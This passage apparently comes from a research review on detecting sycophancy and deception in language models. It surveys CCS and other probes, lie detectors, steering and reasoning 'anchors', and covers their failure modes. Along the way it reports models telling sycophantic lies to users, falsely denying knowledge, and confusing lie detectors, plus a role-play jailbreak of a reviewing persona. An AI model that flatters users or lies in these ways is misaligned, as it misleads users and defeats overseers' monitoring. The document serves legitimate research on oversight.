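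The persona was very bad at spotting invented statistics unless it had been trained on that fault. A model may produce a made-up figure without representing it as false, which would leave the persona nothing to report. Sometimes the persona described a bias correctly in its review but defended it and gave a pass. An automated attacker could also fool the persona after an average of four attempts, often with role-play about hypnosis. Adding a line about jailbreaking to the review instructions stopped these attacks on a Qwen model for 50 attempts, but no variation of the instructions helped with Gemma.

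### Asking for what a better judge would approve

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a way to ask a model for the answer that a better evaluator would reward. During training, each prompt includes a label describing the evaluator that gives the feedback. After training, the tester supplies a label describing a better evaluator than any the model has trained with.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit sum and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Correcting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned s, a measure of how easily the evaluator is swayed, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing earned a higher reward than correcting whenever s was above 1. The model saw the value of s in a label, which the researchers set to 0 at the end.

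Under that label, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. But the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. Overall accuracy was only 73.8% on simple sums.

In a second experiment, researchers trained a Llama model on politically slanted writing, with labels naming the slant, then asked it for unbiased text. Labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, not trained on the slanted writing, reached 82.0% with the same request. In this case, the method repaired part of the damage from the slanted data, but avoiding that data would have worked better.

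In the proposed test, the result would be a second forecast of approval rather than the model's best answer, but it would still be useful. If a model gives "Sydney" for an easily swayed evaluator and "Canberra" for a strict one, the tester learns that the model can tell the two evaluators apart. But when no evaluator in the training data could have judged the question, the model has to guess what an ideal evaluator would say.

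### The neutral question has a rater too

With all these methods, the answer a model gives as its best may only be what a typical rater would accept, which is the objection raised earlier about the human simulator. MASK's consistency checks wouldn't catch a model that answers this way, because a consistent picture of the rater would produce consistent answers.

Using separate conversations partly answers this objection because it removes the particular user whose approval is in question, but it can't remove a preference that raters share.

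OpenAI's scheme rewards admissions, so a model loses nothing by confessing that it told a user what they wanted to hear. However, a judge still evaluates the confession, and the model may learn what sort of confession that judge accepts. In the weak-judge experiment, honesty improved even though the judge was easy to fool, which is encouraging. The researchers could establish this only because they had a stronger evaluator to check the confessions.

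The most direct reply is to check the method on questions where the tester knows the answer but many people get it wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's questions come close to this. Many of the false claims are popular myths, and both models chose the correction more than 98% of the time. The models' answers were clearly not predictions of what an average person believes, but they could still be predictions of what a well-informed rater would say, since that rater would know that swimming after lunch is safe.

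To rule that out, the tester needs information that the model has and its raters lacked. The invented biases in the Llama model are a good example, because nobody could have recognised them from the replies alone. The adapter revealed them, so a model can sometimes report information that an outside judge would miss. But this took special training, and the same model disclosed none of the biases when researchers simply asked.

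## Can probes separate what a model believes from what it thinks people believe?

Training on ratings shapes a model's reply even when a tester asks for its best answer. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations instead of its written reply. It can also measure both what the model believes and what it thinks people believe at the moment it answers the user, whereas separate conversations only show how the model replies in other circumstances. Questioning the model about the user could change its next reply, and a probe makes those questions unnecessary.

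To use a probe, the tester needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models. The tester also has to know which direction in the activations to read. Researchers can train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but where those people are wrong, the probe may learn what people take to be true. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels to train on.

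### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" CCS writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions in the dataset from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each result into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

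[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The part in square brackets measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The other part measures confidence. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and "No" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would be consistent, but the confidence term would raise its loss to 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.15 in the first example.

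Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and that probe.

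A smaller experiment is more relevant to sycophancy. The researchers began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can stay accurate when the model's answers become less accurate, although the evidence comes from one model and the prompts didn't include anyone's opinion.

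CCS also doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, and a tester could do the same with a few questions whose answers are known. If the labels were reversed, the probe would indicate that the model believes the answer is Sydney.

### A short list of truth-like features

People's beliefs are roughly consistent too, so a model's representation of what people think could also satisfy the conditions that CCS imposes. Burns expected this, and conjectured that a very capable model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, including what it believes and what a human would say. Researchers could find these features one at a time, each time searching for one that has a low loss but doesn't correlate with those already found. He usually imagined that one to three bits of further information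 would then identify the model's belief, enough to choose among two to eight candidates.

Hard questions could supply one of those bits. If only the model can answer a question, the feature for what a human would say should be near 50%, while the feature for what the model believes should be near 0% or 100%. A tester who found both features would have the model's best answer and roughly the answer it expects people to approve, at least on factual questions where people approve of what they already believe.

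Burns said the CCS paper doesn't show that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, and that the question remains open for both current and future models. He guessed that the models of 2022 had only a feature that roughly matched what a human would say is true. If he was right, CCS found that feature in the paper's experiments, and the models had no separate feature for their own beliefs.

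His way of choosing between the features also assumes that people recognize when they don't know something. In the earlier example of the long proof, the raters miss the error and confidently accept the proof. A feature for their opinion would then indicate just as much confidence as one for the model's belief. The tester would need questions that people would admit they can't answer.

### Any opinion satisfies the conditions

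*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the consistency conditions don't single out knowledge. Any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the user thinks the answer is yes, defines a probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0. A probe for the user's opinion can therefore have the same loss as a perfect probe for the truth.

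The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and the probes had to classify each as positive or negative. One version of the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had picked at random. The probes classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention Alice, but when it did, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted her opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive.

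The activations still contained both pieces of information. In a plot, they formed two main groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group was divided by what the review really said. This is fairly good news for the proposed test, which needs both, but we can't be sure which one an unsupervised method has found.

The probes may not have been reading Alice's opinion either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the words "positive" and "negative" in the prompt matched. Similarly, if a user has just typed "Sydney", a probe for the user's view might only be detecting that word.

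Another of their experiments is harder to explain by matching words. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer for the text being tested. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, though they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

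Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea that a model represents only a few viewpoints. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, so it probably represents many of them. Burns thought it would rarely help a model to represent what, say, Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt called for it. This disagreement hardly matters when the user has just stated an opinion, because on either view the model would represent that opinion. It matters more when the tester is looking for the opinion of a rater whom the prompt never mentions.

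### Attempts at a repair

Later methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Agreement seems to be more salient in the model than these features of style, which is a problem for a test about agreement.

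The methods included probes trained on labelled easy examples, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they would also work on hard ones. When the researchers asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Training on labelled easy questions therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem.

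Canavan and colleagues also tried something close to Burns's list by combining many unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one had found the right concept. This helped with some distracting features, but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposed removing distracting features by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this method on part of their tests and didn't think the results changed their conclusions.

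Another of their results counts against choosing a feature by its confidence. They mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. With every method they tested, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores; 50% would mean the politics scores varied just as much. If a probe also gives confident scores to claims with no correct answer, those scores are weak evidence that it has found the model's knowledge.

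Unsupervised methods may do even worse at finding an individual rater's tastes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether a consistency-based method could find the preferred poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing because the model had no information about the preference. A probe for approval will therefore probably need real ratings to train on.

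### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

Probes do considerably better with some labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 12 + 25 = 47, the model answers "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

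They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the output was correct, and applied them to Bob's. A probe trained this way could have learned to detect either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. The two differ only on Bob's prompts, so applying the probe there tests which one it learned.

The probes had mostly learned the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder version, the probes trained on Alice's easiest questions and were tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's own answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on Alice's answers to hard questions. The best method reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. CCS reached 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data,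 as its inventors intended.

Probes in the middle layers tended to give the correct answer even for Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A tester who chose a late layer could therefore get a probe that repeats the model's answer and shows no conflict.

In the reverse experiment, which is just as useful for the proposed test, the researchers trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and then applied them to Alice's prompts. The probes didn't simply follow the model's output, so the activations seem to carry both sets of answers, whichever one the model gives. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, such as judging a review by whether it contains any word from a list of positive words. A probe might therefore detect the feature a rule uses rather than anything that deserves to be called Bob's belief.

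Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the normal pattern of probe readings across layers from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Part of this score may come from detecting Bob's name, since the detectors still scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on a dataset about capital cities, where the models barely learned Bob's mistakes.

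### What Noor believes and what the reader knows

Bob is a way of answering that researchers trained into the model, whereas Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs that a model has to work out for itself. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model reads the story followed by a statement about the pitcher.

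| Version | Statement | True for Noor | True for an all-knowing reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor doesn't see it | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor doesn't see it | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

Because all four combinations occur, a probe can't identify Noor's belief just from the facts. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could predict what the all-knowing reader would think. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both beliefs.

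In stories where the character had missed the change, Mistral was right about the character's belief only 33% of the time, even though some of its heads carried the information. The researchers then steered the heads towards a direction meaning "true for the character, false for the reader". This raised accuracy on those stories to 66%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character had seen the change. Steering towards the character's belief alone, without contrasting it with the reader's, had almost no effect.

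*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models' representations of beliefs improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. It also reports that a model's representation of what an all-knowing observer would believe is fairly stable, while its representation of other people's beliefs shifts with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. If this also holds for users' beliefs, the probe for what people believe will be less reliable than the probe for what the model believes.

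### Where a model keeps the two views apart

Recent work on how models separate belief from fact suggests where a tester might look. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's activations from one prompt into another and watched how the answer changed.

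One part, called the slot, holds the colour. Changing it affected answers about the real cup almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, the router, is active at the end of the question and selects which view the model reports. In 100% of cases, copying in the belief router made the model switch from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and copying in the reality router did the opposite. The two routers were largely separate, and removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%.

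Yet a linear probe on the colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The model encoded this information but didn't use it to select the answer. The same could happen in a sycophancy test. A probe on the word "Sydney" might show that the model has encoded it as the user's opinion, while the model chooses between that opinion and the facts later, as it begins its answer. These experiments didn't examine whether sycophantic answers use the router for belief, which would be worth checking.

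A signal that someone's view differs from the facts may not be specific to people, either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B responded to all three. The correlation between the heads' effects in the belief stories and in the code was 0.87. Steering with a direction taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with one taken from the belief stories.

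So a probe that seems to detect "the user is wrong" may be detecting any mismatch between a representation and the current facts. It could, for example, respond to an outdated map pasted into the chat. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. To check what a probe detects, a tester can include items in which a document contains the error but nobody endorses it.

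### From a character's belief to a user's approval

Work on sycophancy has started to isolate the effect of a user's opinion on a model's activations. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses matched versions of each question, with and without the opinion, and with an answer that agrees or disagrees with it. Comparing the activations across these versions gives a direction for the stated belief. A tester can use this direction to see how the opinion changes the model's processing, but not whether the model represents the opinion as the user's view or has started to accept it.

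*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses probes on the activations of reasoning models to predict how far they lean towards the correct answer over the user's wrong suggestion, measured as the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. This single number could be the same for a model that the user has convinced and a model that is only going along. On one of the models, text-only classifiers also identified sycophancy better than the probes did.

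The proposed test needs two readings, and the table about Noor suggests how to get them. The tester would collect candidate answers that are correct and popular, correct and unpopular, wrong and popular, and wrong and unpopular, with ratings from real people. The tester would then train one probe on correctness and another on approval. The four groups need to be balanced because if correctness and approval agreed on 90% of the training items, a probe that read only correctness would score 90% as a probe for approval but be wrong on every item where the two differ.

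The tester could apply two such probes as the model answers "Sydney". If they show that the model still treats Canberra as the correct answer and Sydney as the popular one, that would be better evidence of sycophancy than a changed answer alone. This method would also cover models that don't admit to the conflict when asked.

This evidence still falls short of a test for sycophancy. In the experiments with Noor and Anna, the prompt states the truth, so the model needs only reading comprehension to work out the "all-knowing" view. In the Sydney example, the model has to recall the truth from memory, and the only statement in the prompt is the user's false one. The quirky models come closer to this case, since they have to do the sums themselves. The next section covers how truth probes perform when the prompt contains a real user's opinion.

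What people believe can also differ from what they approve of. A user who has quarrelled with a friend may partly know they were at fault and still prefer a reply that takes their side. Probes for what a user wants, like those of Cheng and colleagues, come closer to measuring approval, but they describe the user rather than each candidate answer. None of the studies here decodes both the model's own belief and the approval it expects for each answer.

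It is also unclear whose belief a probe detects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* notes that a belief could belong to the underlying model, to one conversation or to a persona the model has adopted. It also finds that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason, so a probe trained on short factual statements might miss what the model has come to believe after a page of reasoning with a user.

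Most of these experiments used models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, some with less than 1 billion, and many of those models are several years old. Probes may work better on larger models, since those of Mallen and colleagues recovered more from more capable base models. But frontier models have had far more training on human ratings than most of the models here, which could change how they represent approval. Their developers have the access needed to test this. They could start with facts that the model knows and its raters don't, because those are the only cases where a probe for the model's belief should have to disagree with a probe for people's belief.

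## Do probes for truth and lying catch sycophantic answers?

The meaning of a probe's output depends on how the probe was trained. Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a tester applies a probe to the model's activations. A sycophancy probe, trained on replies labelled as sycophantic or not, might give this reply a 90% chance of being sycophantic. A belief probe, trained on true and false statements, might give the claim a 3% chance of being true.

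Only the belief probe identifies one of the two answers in the proposed comparison, the one the model judges best. A sycophancy probe may detect only whether the model appears to be giving in to a user. It could then give the same reading whether the user had convinced the model or the model still believed that Canberra was the capital.

### Truth probes on a sycophantic answer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested belief probes on sycophancy in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical.

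For sycophancy, the researchers first asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science and maths questions with nothing else in the prompt, and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who suggested an answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the user's, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography, in which the user suggested the answer the model already held. Because the model agrees with the user in both replies, a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

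They also built a set of "expectation-inverted" lies, in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of truth or lie | The same kind | above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |
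| One of the five truth types | Expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | close to the best single-kind probe |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types generally worked on the other four, but they were almost useless on sycophantic lies. Probes from earlier work, including Contrast-Consistent Search, also failed on these lies.

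The low score of 0.28 mostly reflects the labels. A probe that has learned to treat true statements as lies should do worse than chance on ordinary statements, and reversing its output would give 0.72. The truth probes' 0.55 on the same data is more worrying. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. Their score was near neither, so a single instruction to pretend was enough to disrupt them.

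### Did the model lie or change its mind?

Ying and colleagues measured the model's belief only before the user spoke. If the supposed professor convinced the model, its new answer was sincere, and a perfect belief probe would rate that answer as true. Let u be the share of the labelled lies in which this happened. A perfect probe would rank every other lie below the honest replies but could only guess at the sincere ones, so its AUROC would be

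(1 − u) × 1 + u × 0.5 = 1 − u/2.

An AUROC of 0.55 would need u = 0.9, which is high but not absurd. In the chatroom experiment by Huang and colleagues, less than 6% of the public endorsements of the false answer came from agents that still gave the true answer in private. Llama also gave in on only 8.5% of the science questions. It did so more often where it had been less confident, as one would expect if it treated the expert's opinion as evidence.

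A tester could settle this by using the truth probe only on questions where the model still gives its original answer when asked privately after the user has spoken. If the probe still scored 0.55, the probe would be at fault.

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, also seems to make probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar shift only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. It is also possible that assistants take users' claims more seriously, so more of their answers labelled as lies are sincere.

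The researchers could account for nearly all the differences in transfer by comparing the probes' weights. For Llama 70B, a probe has 8,192 weights, but the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most differences between two sets of weights hardly affect the readings. They therefore measured the similarity of two probes with weights a and b as

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations and gives more influence to the directions along which they vary most. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't warn a tester in advance, though, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie.

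### When compliance passes for truth

Probes trained on true and false statements may also detect something else that tends to accompany truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having three models play roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant says consistently across five samples. This definition suits the proposed test, unlike the expectation-inverted labels.

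At first, the honest replies came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the role, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both replies under the role's prompt. In a further test, the true answer broke an instruction. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

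| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same plus a third topic and orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Almost all the earlier probes did far worse than chance when truth conflicted with an instruction. They seem to have learned to classify compliant answers as true, which is usually correct when a model has been told to be honest. This could also explain the failure on sycophantic lies. In the pairs that Ying and colleagues built, the model goes along with the user whether it is lying or honest, so a probe that tracked compliance would give similar readings for both replies and score about 0.5.

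The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this. Its training data include questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so the model can't both comply and tell the truth. Each possible answer is labelled by whether it is correct. The probe also scored 1.00 when the prompt gave the model a persona who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. A user's mistaken belief is a similar distraction, so this probe is a promising candidate for reading the answer the model judges best.

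This method still needs to be tested on sycophantic answers. The researchers used explicit roles and single questions, whereas a user may pressure a model over several turns. Their checks may also have missed other confusions. On Gemma 4, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests designed to expose confusions, but scored only 0.17 when both replies appeared under the same role prompt.

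### Intent, roles and false alarms

Some lie detectors look for an intention to deceive rather than a belief. Researchers usually record the model's activations on the same factual statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be deceptive, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe ignores the last five tokens (word fragments) of the statement, where the text would reveal whether the statement is true.

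Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the topic of the facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

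The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, the best single probe 0.72, and the best probe for each dataset 0.80. The researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing its results, so 0.80 overstates the benefit of matching the probe to the type of lie. Matching still helps, because the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

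The biggest gain came on examples from MASK in which the model knows the fact. The standard probe scored 0.37, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.70. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers an airline executive's question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

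An intent probe doesn't show which answer the model judges best, and it may find nothing when a model flatters a user out of habit. A lack of intent may also explain why the probe failed when Wen and colleagues tried it.

### Adding more kinds of lie

If a probe misses sycophancy, the obvious fix is to add sycophancy to its training data. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it worked well on every one. So a direction in the activations separates truth from lies in all these domains, but training on one domain at a time doesn't find it.

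However, the model may not use this direction when it answers. Steering Llama 8B along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers on factual questions, while steering along most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it. A probe can still be a useful detector if what it reads doesn't affect the answer, but there is then less reason to call its output the model's belief.

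The combined probe had also been trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and mixed, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The probe trained on the mixture never did best. On one dataset, where Mistral Small falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous, a probe trained mainly on ordinary lies scored 0.14. A probe trained on half of that dataset scored 0.94 on the other half, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies, but the probe trained on other lies tended to label the lies as honest and the honest answers as lies.

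The best layer also varied by dataset. Moving from an early layer to a later one raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a dataset where the model lies about its own identity, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on one where it gives wrong answers in a harmful context. A tester therefore can't assume that the layer that worked best for another kind of lie will work best for sycophancy.

Training a probe on sycophantic answers brings back the doubt about whether the answers labelled as lies are lies. If the user had convinced the model in many of those cases, a probe that learns to flag them will also flag sincere changes of mind. It will catch many answers that shifted towards the user, but comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion would do that without access to activations.

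### Probes that recognise giving in

A model may represent sycophancy about facts differently from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. The assistant's next reply is sycophantic if it accepts the false claim or adopts the user's opinion.

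They trained a probe on each type and tested it on both:

| Model and test conversations | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent the two types in much the same way, while Llama represents them largely separately. Steering results supported this. In Gemma, a direction taken from either type changed the rate of both by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, a direction taken from the same type changed the rate by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions, while a direction taken from the other type changed it by only 11 and 19. The cosine between the two directions was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

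Llama's two directions are separate, and adjusting each one individually reduced its sycophancy about opinions to 7%. Steering with one combined direction could reduce it to 14% at best before too many replies became unclear. Two models are too few to show which pattern is typical, so a tester would have to check each new model.

Baez and colleagues' sycophancy probes use activations from the end of the reply, when the model had already given in or held firm. GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first message, so a model that gave in may never have held the position it abandoned. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of them in a sample of 100. The researchers balanced conversation length and the wording of the pushback, but they caution that the sets may still differ in other ways, particularly for facts in Llama, where steering had its weakest effect.

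Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to make such probes less dependent on their training data. They had small Llama models answer questions as sycophantic characters, such as a yes-man and a flatterer, and as critics and sceptics. They found the directions along which the characters' average activations differed most. A probe trained on a reply's position along the top three directions usually transferred better to other datasets than one trained on the full activations, though it sometimes did worse on its own dataset.

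The five sycophancy datasets still formed two clusters, and probes that used full activations transferred poorly between them. This separation fits the split in Llama between facts and opinions, but the test sets had only 22 to 40 items each, which may exaggerate it. Persona coordinates measure how much a reply resembles a yes-man's, but they don't show whether the model believes what it says.

### The sentence that commits the model

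A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a probe could in principle catch the moment when it gives in. *Sycophantic Anchors*, mentioned earlier for its measure of how far a model leans towards the user's answer, also looks for the sentences that commit a model to a wrong suggestion. To find them, the researcher cut off the reasoning just before a sentence and had the model finish it 20 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if

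(share of correct answers without it) − (share of correct answers with it) ≥ 0.5.

In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens where tectonic plates meet, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer.

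Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished these sentences from ones that commit the model to the correct answer, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 50%. At the end of the prompt, before the reasoning started, probes predicted a coming anchor with 55% to 68% accuracy, which rose to 73% to 78% at the anchor itself. A tester who probed the model only before it began to reason would miss much of this change.

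The labels are unusually good in one respect, because they are based on how a sentence affects the answer rather than how it sounds. But the wording of sycophantic anchors often shows that they lead to the wrong answer. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in them as in correct anchors. With a looser threshold for what counts as an anchor, the probe clearly beat a text-only classifier in the Llama model (92% against 77%). The two were close in both Qwen models, and the text classifier did better in Falcon. So in three of the four models, the probe may have added little to what a reader could see in the text.

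*Sycophantic Anchors* checks that a model knows the answers by keeping only questions that the model gets right in more than half of ten neutral attempts. A model that is right six times out of ten passes, although it has no firm belief to abandon. All the questions were multiple-choice science questions, and the method works only for questions with a correct answer.

### Checking a probe against an elicited belief

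Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) came closer to what the proposed test needs. They trained probes on 163,016 mostly artificial conversations, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They then tested whether the probes could detect falsehoods in conversations that don't establish what the model believes.

One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat their government's position. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by whether they were false, not by whether the model believed them. None of the probes' training data was specifically about Chinese politics, so their success suggests that the models do represent these answers as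 false. However, the researchers dropped every answer that Haiku placed between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive, and much sycophancy probably falls in that range. The false answers also suit a government rather than the user, so they resemble sycophancy towards someone outside the conversation.

The other test first established what the model believed, by keeping only multiple-choice questions that it answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different answer. From the replies that didn't mention the key, they took one that followed the hint and one that kept to the original answer. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the response, and compared the probe's readings for the two responses.

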